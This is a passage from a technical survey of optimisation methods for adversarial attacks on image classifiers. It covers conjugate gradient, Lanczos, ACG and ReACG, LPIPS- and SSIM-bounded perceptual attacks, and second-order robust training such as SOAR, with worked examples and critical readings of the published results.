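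This limits how useful CG is to an attacker. When it converges in a step or two, κ is close to 1 and the solution is close to the gradient direction, so computing the curvature gains little. Curvature helps most at large budgets, where CG needs the most steps and the quadratic model is least accurate. However, the bound can be too pessimistic. If only a few eigenvalues are large, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for image classifiers, CG takes roughly one step for each of them and then converges as if they were absent.

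### When the matrix is not positive definite

If λ is below the largest eigenvalue of H, the penalised model has no maximum, but CG may still return an answer. At λ = 2 in the example, A = diag(−1, 1), and the first step gives (1.67, 3.33). The next direction is p = (4.44, 2.22). Since pᵀAp = −14.8, α is negative and the second step moves backwards along p, to (−1, 2). This point solves the equation exactly, but it is the false solution from the previous section.

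CG already computes pᵀAp, and a value of zero or less shows that A is not positive definite. Minimising ‖Aδ − g‖² instead makes CG work for any invertible matrix, as Pearlmutter suggests for Newton's method. But this squares the condition number, from 21 to 441, and CG still converges to the false solution.

The Steihaug–Toint method, named after Trond Steihaug and Philippe Toint, puts the warning sign to use. It drops the penalty, runs CG with A = −H from δ = 0, and stops as soon as one of three things happens:

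- If pᵀAp is zero or negative, the model does not curve downward along p, and the method follows p to the edge of the budget.
- If the next step would leave the budget, the method stops where the step crosses the edge.
- If the residual is small enough, the method returns the current δ, which is a maximum inside the budget.

Steihaug–Toint works well for many problems in general optimisation because there is no λ to find, but it often does poorly on attacks. In the two-pixel example, pᵀAp is −7 at the first step, so the method returns the plain gradient direction. This gives Q = 1.93 instead of 2.00 with a budget of 0.707, and 93 instead of 162 with a budget of 10.05. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's cross-entropy never has downward curvature, so for these networks the method always stops at the first step and the Hessian contributes nothing.

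The Lanczos method keeps going. It builds perpendicular unit vectors v₀, v₁, … that span the same Krylov subspace as CG, beginning with the gradient scaled to length 1. For each new vector it multiplies the latest one by H and removes the parts that lie along the latest two. In this basis H shrinks to a small matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and right beside it. In the example, two products give

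T = [1.4 0.8; 0.8 2.6]

whose eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the same as those of H. The attacker can then solve the trust-region problem for T exactly, upward curvature included, and translate the answer back into pixels. After one product the result is the gradient direction, as with Steihaug–Toint, but after two it is (0.5, 0.5). The basis does not depend on λ, so the same products serve every budget. T also gives an estimate of the largest eigenvalue, from below, which helps when choosing a penalty weight.

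A Krylov subspace can need many dimensions when λ is close to the largest eigenvalue. Al Daas and Gould use an extended Krylov subspace, which also includes products with the inverse of the matrix. If the matrix is not positive definite, they first add a large enough multiple of the identity to make it positive definite, then correct for this shift in the small problem solved in the subspace. The convergence rate then depends on the fourth root of the condition number instead of the square root. For κ = 10,000, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 23 dimensions, compared with about 230 steps of ordinary CG.

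They compared their method with a Lanczos solver and a third method on 93 test problems with at least 1,000 variables, and none was best overall. The Lanczos solver was often very effective with small budgets, while the inverse products helped more with large ones. When they solved a problem again with a smaller budget, the subspace needed to grow in only six of the 93 cases.

The inverse products require a factorisation of the matrix, and hence the matrix itself. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and a Hessian of nearly 23 billion entries, so for attacks on images of that size the Lanczos method is the more practical choice. (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's quadratic attack uses yet another solver, Frank–Wolfe, which also needs only products.)

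### When the gradient is zero

All of these methods start from g, so they have nothing to work with if g is zero. The best perturbation for the quadratic model is then the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to the budget, in either direction (provided that the eigenvalue is positive). Power iteration finds it by starting from a random unit vector, multiplying by H, scaling the result back to length 1, and repeating. With H = diag(3, 1):

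| Products with H | Direction | Curvature along it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.72 |
| 1 | (0.91, 0.41) | 2.67 |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.15) | 2.96 |

Each multiplication by H shrinks the second entry relative to the first by a factor of 3, the ratio of the eigenvalues. If the two largest eigenvalues are almost equal, the direction converges slowly, but this does little harm because the curvature is almost the same along both eigenvectors. A large negative eigenvalue is a more serious problem, since power iteration converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. Adding a multiple of the identity to H prevents this.

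Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, depends on this case. The attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction. Training then adds this divergence to the loss as a penalty. Since the attack doesn't use the correct label, the method also works on unlabelled images.

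The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and nonnegative everywhere else, so its gradient at δ = 0 is zero. Its Hessian there is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the same matrix as for the cross-entropy of a ReLU network. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which could otherwise lead the iteration to the wrong direction. The Hessian-vector product also takes less computation because one of the two gradients in the difference formula is known to be zero, and the scaling step makes the division by t unnecessary. Miyato and colleagues typically used a single iteration, so finding the perturbation took little more than one extra gradient computation.

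### GMRES and the wrong direction

SOAE, the attack by Qian and colleagues, uses products with H to approximate H⁻¹g, which the previous section showed is the wrong direction when the loss curves upward. Their solver is GMRES ("generalised minimal residual"), which picks the δ in a Krylov subspace that minimises ‖g − Hδ‖. Unlike CG, it doesn't require a positive definite matrix. But a δ with a small residual nearly solves Hδ = g without necessarily raising the loss.

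The attack starts GMRES from δ = g. In the two-pixel example, one step moves δ from (1, 2) to (0.33, 2), cutting the change to the first pixel by two thirds, even though the loss curves upward most there. With both perturbations scaled to size 0.707, the step lowers Q from 1.93 to 1.77. CG on (λI − H)δ = g would also use Hessian-vector products, but it would improve on the gradient direction if λ exceeded the largest eigenvalue of H.

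Qian and colleagues estimate the products by differencing gradients. On MNIST, the attack worked best with a step length below 0.00001 and clearly worse with one above 0.0001. At 0.01, most of the altered images no longer fooled the model. These thresholds are hard to carry over to another model because the method multiplies the step by an unscaled gradient, so the distance moved depends on how steep the loss is.

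At the solver tolerances they recommend, GMRES needs 65 to 117 products for a CIFAR-10 image and 746 to 1,324 for an ImageNet image. They stress that the attack needs fewer than four iterations while PGD needs 7 to 20, but each iteration includes a full GMRES run, so three iterations on CIFAR-10 take roughly 200 to 350 gradient computations.

If the test networks used ReLU, as ResNets normally do, GMRES should finish a CIFAR-10 image in nine products, for the same reason as CG. It needed many times more, which suggests that the finite differences contained substantial rounding error or crossed kinks. If so, it is hard to say which direction the attack followed, and the attack's success is weak evidence for H⁻¹g.

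SOAE was a stronger attack than AutoAttack on several adversarially trained networks, but not all. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with SOAR, a penalty that uses second derivatives, accuracy was 35.45% under SOAE and only 19.66% under AutoAttack, so SOAE missed many errors that existing attacks could find. AutoAttack was also stronger on a network trained with SOAE's own examples, where accuracy was 45.98% under AutoAttack and 49.27% under SOAE. Still, 45.98% was better than the 40.59% of the network trained with PGD, so the examples were useful for training. All these figures call for some caution, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tables list identical accuracies for the SOAR-trained ResNet18 on clean images (87.95%) and under PGD (56.06%), which looks like a copying error.

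### Nonlinear conjugate gradient

Everything so far solves a linear system for one quadratic model. Nonlinear CG drops the model and climbs the real loss, using only gradients. At each step it combines the new gradient with the previous direction:

s_new = g_new + β · s_old

There are several formulas for β. Hestenes and Stiefel's version, written for maximisation, is

β = −(g_newᵀy) / (s_oldᵀy), where y = g_old − g_new

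Nonlinear CG uses the change in the gradient, y, in place of a product with the Hessian. On a quadratic function with an exact search for the best step length, it takes the same steps as linear CG. In the example at λ = 5, the second gradient is (0.444, −0.222) and the formula gives β = 0.049, as in linear CG. On a neural network, the curvature changes from step to step, so this equivalence no longer holds.

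*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) combines nonlinear CG with the penalties of the earlier sections to attack networks that identify a radio transmitter or the modulation of its signal. The altered signal must remain decodable, so its bit error rate and energy are limited. An augmented Lagrangian handles these limits, and nonlinear CG solves the problem in its inner loop. The attacks cut the classifiers' accuracy by up to a factor of three. As printed, the quadratic part of the penalty also grows when the signal is well within a limit so, unlike a penalty on violations alone, it discourages leaving any of the budget unused.

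### The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack

The best-known use of nonlinear CG in image attacks is Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. It is a fixed-budget attack under the ℓ∞ norm, with the margin between logits as its loss. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and the new direction s, using the formula for β above. If the denominator is zero, set β to zero.
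2. Move every pixel by the step length in the direction of s's sign, and project onto the budget.
3. At preset checkpoints, halve the step length and return to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint at the same step length.

The third rule comes from APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size. The step length starts at 2ε, the full width of the budget. Taking signs and skipping the search for the best step length both break conjugacy, so none of the convergence theory for CG applies.

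Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG against APGD on 64 robust models from RobustBench: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. The budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet, and each run had 100 steps. ACG with five starting points beat APGD with five on 63 of the 64. These are four of the results, as the percentage of images that the model misclassified under attack (including those it gets wrong anyway):

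| Model | APGD, 1 start | ACG, 1 start | APGD, 5 starts | ACG, 5 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 48.73 | 53.40 | 49.67 | 55.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-106-16 | 34.43 | 34.70 | 34.71 | 35.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 68.53 | 68.12 | 68.74 | 68.52 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 58.88 | 59.36 | 58.96 | 59.92 |

The first row shows the largest gain, and the third shows the only case where ACG did worse. Most of the other gains are small but consistent, between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points, and they take no extra time per step. On about three quarters of the models, ACG from a single start did at least as well as APGD from five starts, in about a third of the time.

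### Why it finds more errors

Yamamura and colleagues say they tried CG because it is known for handling ill-conditioned problems. However, their experiments suggest that their attack, ACG, works because it searches more of the region allowed by the perturbation budget.

The margin loss always targets the wrong class with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10 models, this target class changed at least once during the attack for 42% of images with ACG, compared with 1.4% with APGD. Among the images that only ACG attacked successfully, 96% ended with a different target class from APGD's. APGD's steps tend to cross the edge of the budget, and the projection then returns it close to its previous position. ACG moves further per step, and its recent positions are less clustered according to an index that links positions closer than a threshold, measures how tightly the links cluster, and averages over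 all thresholds.

These are correlations, but Yamamura and colleagues also switched between CG and ordinary gradient directions partway through the attack on the WideResNet-28-4 model. Using CG until the first halving of the step length and ordinary gradients afterwards gave 55.77%, the same as using CG throughout. The reverse order gave 50.85%, little better than APGD's 49.67%. Almost all of the advantage therefore arises while the step length equals the full width of the perturbation budget, when the quadratic model behind CG is least likely to hold.

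A second experiment supports the same interpretation. Convergence proofs for nonlinear CG often require β to be nonnegative, and many implementations replace negative values with zero. Doing so in ACG affected 30% to 41% of the steps and removed most of the benefit. The result on the same model fell to 50.68%, and on two other models ACG dropped slightly below APGD. A negative β turns the search partly against its previous direction, which helps an attack move from one local maximum to another but has little to do with solving a linear system efficiently.

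### ReACG

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) takes the exploration idea further with ReACG, a modified version of ACG. In ACG, β occasionally reached about 500. The previous direction then far outweighs the new gradient, so the attack repeats nearly the same direction. When |β| exceeds the average ratio between the entries of the gradient and those of the previous direction, ReACG recomputes β from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also keeps the long initial steps for more of the run, with the first checkpoint moved from 22% of the steps to 43% after an automatic search on five CIFAR-10 models.

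ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy on 25 of 30 leading models with the margin loss, and on 28 with the scaled margin, when run for 100 steps from the original image. The gains over ACG were again small, mostly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For a large ImageNet transformer, robust accuracy was 61.34% under APGD, 60.84% under ACG and 60.74% under ReACG. Robust accuracy was lowest under ReACG on all ten ImageNet models, which fits the explanation, since a thousand classes give the attack more possible targets.

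The main exceptions were defences that combine two networks. On one of these, APGD left 69.42% and ReACG 70.10%, but each attack succeeded on some images where the other failed, so running both would find more errors than either alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was ahead up to about 200 steps, but plain ACG found more errors from 400 steps onwards.

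## Attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity

Some attacks also use conjugate gradient with a matrix that describes the size of the perturbation instead of the curvature of the loss. These attacks replace the norm with a measure of visual similarity, because norms agree poorly with human vision. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel gives a large ℓ2 perturbation that nobody notices.

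*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduces two attacks that use the same similarity measure, LPIPS. PPGD keeps the constraint and approximates the projection, while LPA uses a penalty. Few papers compare the two approaches so directly.

### A distance between activations

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes two images through a trained image classifier and compares the outputs of its inner layers, the activations. Each position in a layer has several activations, one per channel, and each channel responds to a particular visual pattern. The computation has four steps:

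1. At every position, scale the activations to length 1.
2. Divide each layer's activations by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers do not dominate.
3. Join the results from all layers into one long vector, φ(x).
4. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two vectors, d = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the perturbation changes the activations at one position from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling to unit length, they change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.283. Dividing by √4, the square root of the number of positions, gives 0.141.

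The original LPIPS also weights the channels to match human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. They take the activations either from the model under attack or from a separate network, usually AlexNet.

Both attacks maximise the margin loss subject to d ≤ ε. This constraint is an ordinary ball in activation space, but the attacker has to find an image, and the images whose activations fall inside the ball form an irregular, non-convex set. No formula gives the nearest point in this set, so each projection requires a search with several passes through the network.

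### PPGD: keeping the constraint

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows the pattern of PGD, a step uphill and then a projection. For an ℓ∞ budget the best step is the sign of the gradient. To find its counterpart for LPIPS, let δ be the change made in one step, g the gradient of the loss and J the matrix of derivatives of the activations φ with respect to the pixels. (In earlier sections J held the derivatives of the logits.) Linearising both the loss and the activations gives

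maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η

where η is the step length in LPIPS. Squaring the constraint turns it into δᵀJᵀJδ ≤ η². At the solution, the gradient of the objective is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so

JᵀJδ = g, up to scale.

The attacker solves this equation and scales the result until ‖Jδ‖ = η.

Here the quadratic form δᵀJᵀJδ measures distance, and the loss is linear. Directions in which this distance grows quickly use up the budget sooner, so the step should move less along them. Dividing by JᵀJ is therefore correct, although dividing by the Hessian of the loss was a mistake in SOAE. For example, if g = (1, 2) and the first pixel affects the activations twice as strongly as the second, then J = diag(2, 1) and the solution is proportional to (0.25, 2). With η = 0.1, this step raises the loss by 0.206, compared with 0.177 for a step of the same LPIPS length along the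 gradient.

The matrix JᵀJ also suits conjugate gradient because it never has negative eigenvalues and is positive definite as long as every change to the image alters some activation. Each product JᵀJv takes one forward pass, which estimates Jv from the activations at x and at x + 0.001v, and one backward pass, which multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations, which can give only a rough solution in a space of 150,528 inputs.

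They tried two ways of projecting onto the bound:

- Newton's method linearises the distance and moves the image down its gradient, aiming 0.01 inside the bound. If d is 0.6, the bound is 0.5 and d falls by 0.1 per unit of ℓ2 movement, the image moves by 1.1. Two or three repetitions are usually enough.
- Bisection shrinks the perturbation towards zero until d equals the bound. Ten halvings locate the right scale.

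### LPA: using a penalty

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) maximises

margin loss − λ · max(0, d − ε)

Despite its name, this is a hinge penalty and not a plain Lagrangian term, so a finite λ can give the constrained answer. The attack works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective and scale it to length 1.
3. Estimate how fast LPIPS changes in that direction, and take a step of LPIPS length η. The length shrinks from ε to ε/10 over the run.
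4. At the end of the run, multiply λ by ten if the image is outside the bound.
5. After five runs, project the image if it is still outside.

The weight can therefore reach 100 in the fifth run. As printed, the algorithm starts each run from the previous result instead of from the original image, so the early runs are still of some use. The shrinking steps also damp the oscillation that a hinge's kink causes, but they don't remove it. With ε = 0.5 the last steps still cover 0.05, which can leave the image outside the bound, so the projection is needed.

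Fast-LPA, a version for training, makes a single run, increasing λ from 1 to 10. It has no final projection, so the images it produces may exceed the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this acceptable for training but not for evaluation.

Their formulas for the number of passes, when AlexNet supplies the distance, are:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
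| PGD | T | T | 40 + 40 |
| PPGD | T(K + n + 5) | T(K + n + 3) | 520 + 440 |
| LPA | 3ST + n + 2 | 2ST + n + 2 | 605 + 405 |
| Fast-LPA | 3T + 1 | 2T + 1 | 31 + 21 |

T is the number of steps per run, K the number of conjugate gradient iterations, n the number of iterations per projection and S the number of runs. The examples use K = 5, n = 3 and S = 5, with 40 steps per run for the first three attacks and ten for Fast-LPA. PPGD and LPA need about the same computation because PPGD's linear systems and projections take about as much as LPA's repeated runs. If the attacked model is also used to compute the distance, LPA needs only 610 passes in total and PPGD needs 920.

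### Which attack is stronger?

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model on Fast-LPA images. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The "union" column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under all of five other attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG (which alters the compressed form of the image), StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly) and ReColorAdv (which changes colours). All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the LPIPS bound is 0.5:

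| Training | No attack | Union | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| PAT, distance from the model itself | 72.6 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 2.4 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 31.1 | 1.6 |

The penalty attack was much the stronger of the two. It left the most robust model with 2.4% accuracy, where PPGD left 29.2%.

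Some of PPGD's weakness comes from the projection. Against the same model, replacing Newton's method with bisection raised accuracy from 28.7% to 45.2% under PPGD, but only from 2.4% to 4.2% under LPA. PPGD projects after every step, so a poor projection weakens it more. But when the model supplied its own distance, bisection gave the stronger attack in both cases.

The two attacks also differ in how visible their changes are at the same bound. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. This table gives the share of pairs that they called different, and each attack's success rate against a PAT model:

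| LPIPS bound | PPGD noticed | PPGD success | LPA noticed | LPA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100% |

Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. At a bound of 0.5, LPA leads PPGD by 30 percentage points, but people noticed its changes three times as often. It is fairer to compare LPA at 0.5 with PPGD at 1, because people noticed about a quarter of the changes in each case. LPA's lead is then under seven points.

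The gains from PAT vary by attack. The AlexNet version and ℓ2 training differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point under the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and JPEG attacks. The AlexNet version was more accurate under StAdv (39.0% versus 22.8%) and ReColorAdv (40.8% versus 31.2%), and these two attacks account for most of its advantage on the union of attacks.

Training with Fast-LPA worked better without a projection step. On CIFAR-10, adding one cut the union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that omitting projection amounts to using a larger bound, so they trained without projection at a bound of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The union accuracy was 4.9%, close to the result with projection. The original model's robustness therefore depended on training images that exceeded its nominal bound.

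### A general-purpose solver

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* takes a different route and hands the problem to PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems whose functions may have kinks. It uses an exact penalty, with the weight μ on the loss instead of on the violation:

minimise −μ · loss + total constraint violation

At each iteration, the solver chooses a direction using linear models of the loss and the constraints, plus a quadratic term. The matrix in that term is a BFGS estimate of the curvature, the kind used in Szegedy and colleagues' solver. If the direction would reduce the constraint violation much less than one chosen only to reduce it, the solver lowers μ and chooses a new direction. It then searches along the direction for a suitable step length.

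Two changes made this practical for images. The first, "constraint folding", merges a photograph's hundreds of thousands of pixel limits into a single constraint requiring the vector of all violations to have length zero. The merged constraint is not differentiable everywhere, which most solvers could not handle. The second caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive margin already means a wrong label. Without the cap, the solver kept raising the loss and was slow to return to the bound.

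The combination, PWCF, stops when both the constraint violation and an estimate of the distance from a stationary point are below 0.01. PGD has no such test and stops after a preset number of steps. A stationary point may not be the worst case, but the test reveals runs that ended too early.

The paper ran all four attacks on the full ImageNet-100 validation set, against a PAT model with a bound of 0.5. Only images within the bound count as successes:

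| Attack | Broke the bound, margin loss | Succeeded, margin loss | Broke the bound, cross-entropy | Succeeded, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% | 5.4% | 25.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% | 0.6% | 93.6% |

These results from another group confirm LPA's advantage over PPGD and show how often Fast-LPA exceeds the bound. With the margin loss, PWCF gained three points over LPA, but it used ten starting points and up to 400 iterations. For ordinary norms, PWCF was about ten times slower than APGD, and the paper does not recommend it for training.

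The paper also used PWCF as a minimum-norm attack on 85 images, and every one had an adversarial example at an LPIPS distance far below 0.5. These small distances show that the model is fragile. They also make 0.5 a poor bound for comparing strong attacks, because a perfect attack would succeed on every image. The paper concludes that 0.5 is too large a bound, but that doesn't quite follow. A bound is too large when people notice the changes, and people missed most of the changes made at 0.5.

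PAT's claim to protect against unfamiliar attacks has also been criticised, but the test behind this criticism reveals little about how well PAT generalises. Under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200, the accuracy of both the PAT model and a model trained on ℓ2 attacks fell to 0%. The median ℓ1 perturbation that PWCF needed to fool the PAT model was 391, about a third of that budget. Almost any model would fail against perturbations three times the size that typically fools it.

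### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an older measure that needs no neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies a term comparing the average brightness of two images by a term comparing their patterns of light and dark. Identical images score 1. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) points out that the product is hard to optimise, but that each term alone is easier to work with because the images that score above a given threshold on it form a convex set, at least in the relevant region.

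The attack therefore sets a threshold for each term and gives each constraint its own multiplier. At every step it moves the perturbation down the gradient of the Lagrangian and raises the multipliers of violated constraints. It repeats the whole process for nine values of the weight c on misclassification, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

The multipliers may not be necessary. Let v be the original image minus its average brightness and u the same for the altered image. Leaving out a small constant, a threshold of 1 − t on the pattern term requires

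‖u − v‖² ≤ t(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

which describes an ℓ2 ball around v/(1 − t). The brightness term only limits the average to an interval. Projecting onto both is easy, unlike projecting onto an LPIPS bound, although pixel limits complicate it and the common version of SSIM, which averages over small windows, loses this simple shape. For the threshold of 0.99 used on CIFAR-10, the ball's radius is about 14% of the length of v, so high-contrast images allow larger perturbations.

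SSIM can differ substantially between adversarial images whose perturbations have nearly the same norm. For one handwritten 3, EAD and a version of the SSIM attack that starts from EAD's result both fooled the model with perturbations of almost equal size (10.95 and 10.88 in the ℓ1 norm, 2.69 and 2.67 in ℓ2). EAD's image had an SSIM of 0.39 and was barely recognisable, while the SSIM attack's image had an SSIM of 0.58 and still looked like a 3.

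PGD fooled an adversarially trained MNIST model on 7% of images, while EAD and the SSIM attacks fooled it on nearly all. Among images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, EAD did as well as the SSIM attacks, with success rates above 80%. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attack beat EAD against the strongest of three defences, by about 10 percentage points at a minimum SSIM of 0.8 and by 20 at 0.9. However, 0.65% of the SSIM attack's successful images scored below 0.7, so the multipliers apparently did not always enforce the thresholds. Hameed and György also found visible changes in images that scored above 0.95.

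### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. An obvious change to an image can produce a small distance, in which case the attack can return images whose changes people would notice. A tiny change can also produce a large distance, but this only makes the bound exclude some images that it should allow.

Most of the evidence concerns tiny changes to which the measure assigns large distances. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies, for which all human judges had agreed on the closer copy. They perturbed that copy until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. Where the AlexNet version of LPIPS had agreed with the judges, PGD reversed its ranking in 78% of cases, and changing a single pixel did so in 82%. SSIM was more stable, with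 reversals in 54% and 18% of cases.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) used ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.05 to push nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images to an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the originals. They call such changes nearly imperceptible. This is doubtful, because 0.05 is about 13/255, and Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks at only 8/255.

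The same paper trains a more robust measure, R-LPIPS, on adversarial examples and uses it to bound LPA. On CIFAR-10, two PAT models had accuracies of 2.1% and 9.8% under the original LPA, and 0.0% and 0.2% under the new version. However, both attacks used a bound of 0.5, and R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so the new attack may have been stronger only because it allowed larger perturbations.

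The best evidence that obvious changes can have small distances comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' own study. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated closely with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94). Yet at the same bound, people noticed LPA's changes roughly two to three times as often as PPGD's. Even when the averages correlate closely, a strong optimiser could still find the images on which the measure is wrong.

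Several groups have tried to make the measure harder to attack. *E-LPIPS* (2019) averages LPIPS over random shifts and colour changes applied to both images. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) limit how fast the network's output can change, which gives provable guarantees. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that these earlier robust measures agree less well with human judgements. They avoid this problem by adversarially training CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Before this training, one CLIP model chose the same image as human judges in 85.1% of comparisons, but in none under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. Afterwards, it agreed with them in 91.1% of comparisons without the attack and 71.8% with it.

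Another precaution is to report several measures. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports LPIPS and six other comparisons with the original image, including SSIM.

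## Training on approximate worst cases

Evaluating a model with a weak attack overestimates its robustness, and training with one may produce a model that resists only that attack, like the FGSM-trained network that PGD fooled every time. However, adversarial training still works even though nobody solves the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so some errors in the solution must be harmless.

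Robust training methods use linear and quadratic approximations of the loss in three ways. Some attack the approximation, which takes less compute than attacking the loss itself, and train on the resulting image. Others skip the attack and add a formula for the predicted rise in loss to the training loss as a regulariser. A third group trains on an upper bound on the loss under attack, so lowering the bound also limits that loss.

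### A penalty on the gradient

For a loss that is linear in δ, the worst case has a simple formula. Hölder's inequality says that gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches this limit. An ℓp budget of ε therefore raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which gives FGSM's gain, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The training loss becomes

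L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

This needs no attack, but the weight update has to differentiate the input gradient g, which takes a second round of backpropagation.

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) tested this penalty on a small ResNet for CIFAR-10. Training with the penalty gave 32.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 0.1% after ordinary training and 42.9% after training on PGD images.

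They use linear regression to show what the penalty misses. If the prediction error is r and the loss is ½r², an ℓ∞ attack can shift the prediction by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights. The worst-case loss is

½(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = ½r² + ε|r|·‖w‖₁ + ½ε²‖w‖₁²

The gradient penalty includes only the middle term, which vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose 100 features are always zero in the training data, so training leaves their weights at random starting values of ±0.1. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes only these features shifts the prediction by 1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. The gradient penalty remains 0 because this increase comes from the last term, which the penalty omits and which comes from the Hessian.

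### SOAR

SOAR, the "second-order adversarial regulariser", bounds the quadratic model Q. Write u for the perturbation δ with a 1 appended, and put the gradient and the Hessian into one matrix, B = [H g; gᵀ 1]. Then Q(δ) = ½uᵀBu − ½. An ℓ∞ budget of ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, so ‖u‖² is at most dε² + 1 and

Q(δ) ≤ ½(dε² + 1)‖B‖ − ½

where ‖B‖ is the largest eigenvalue of B in absolute value. To avoid computing it, Ma and colleagues substitute the average length of Bz for random normal vectors z. They estimate this from a single z and a difference of two gradients.

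The substitution makes the bound invalid, because the average length can be smaller than ‖B‖. For a one-pixel image with g = 1, H = 1 and ε = 1, Q reaches 1.5, but the formula gives about 1.10. The root-mean-square length would have kept the bound valid. Elsewhere the bound is loose. At the end of training, PGD attacks reached a loss of 7.0 within the ℓ∞ budget and 20.15 within the ℓ2 ball that contains it.

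A confident model causes a different problem because its gradient and Hessian are both close to zero at the original image, so the penalty disappears and no longer constrains the weights. When Ma and colleagues applied the formula at the original images, the trained network's average confidence was 99.99%. They therefore use half the budget for a one-step attack, then use the other half to apply the formula at the resulting image.

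The results depend heavily on the attack. These are accuracies in per cent at 8/255:

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scaled margin | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD images | 80.64 | 42.86 | 41.57 | 38.99 | 47.84 |
| Gradient penalty | 65.84 | 32.28 | 31.15 | 27.56 | 35.92 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 53.40 | 18.25 | 35.94 |

(The last three attacks belong to AutoAttack. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs.)

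SOAR beats PGD training by 13 points under the PGD attack, but its robust accuracy is at most 18.25%, less than the gradient penalty alone achieved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, that it may partly mask its gradients, or that the approximation is too crude for this budget. Gradient masking is consistent with the network's average confidence of 97.7%, compared with 70.3% for the PGD-trained network. But they point out that masking cannot be the whole explanation, because SOAR's accuracy is still 36% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With the budget halved to 4/255, SOAR still did worse than PGD training under the scaled-margin attack, with 52.6% accuracy compared with 60.1%.

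### CURE and LLR

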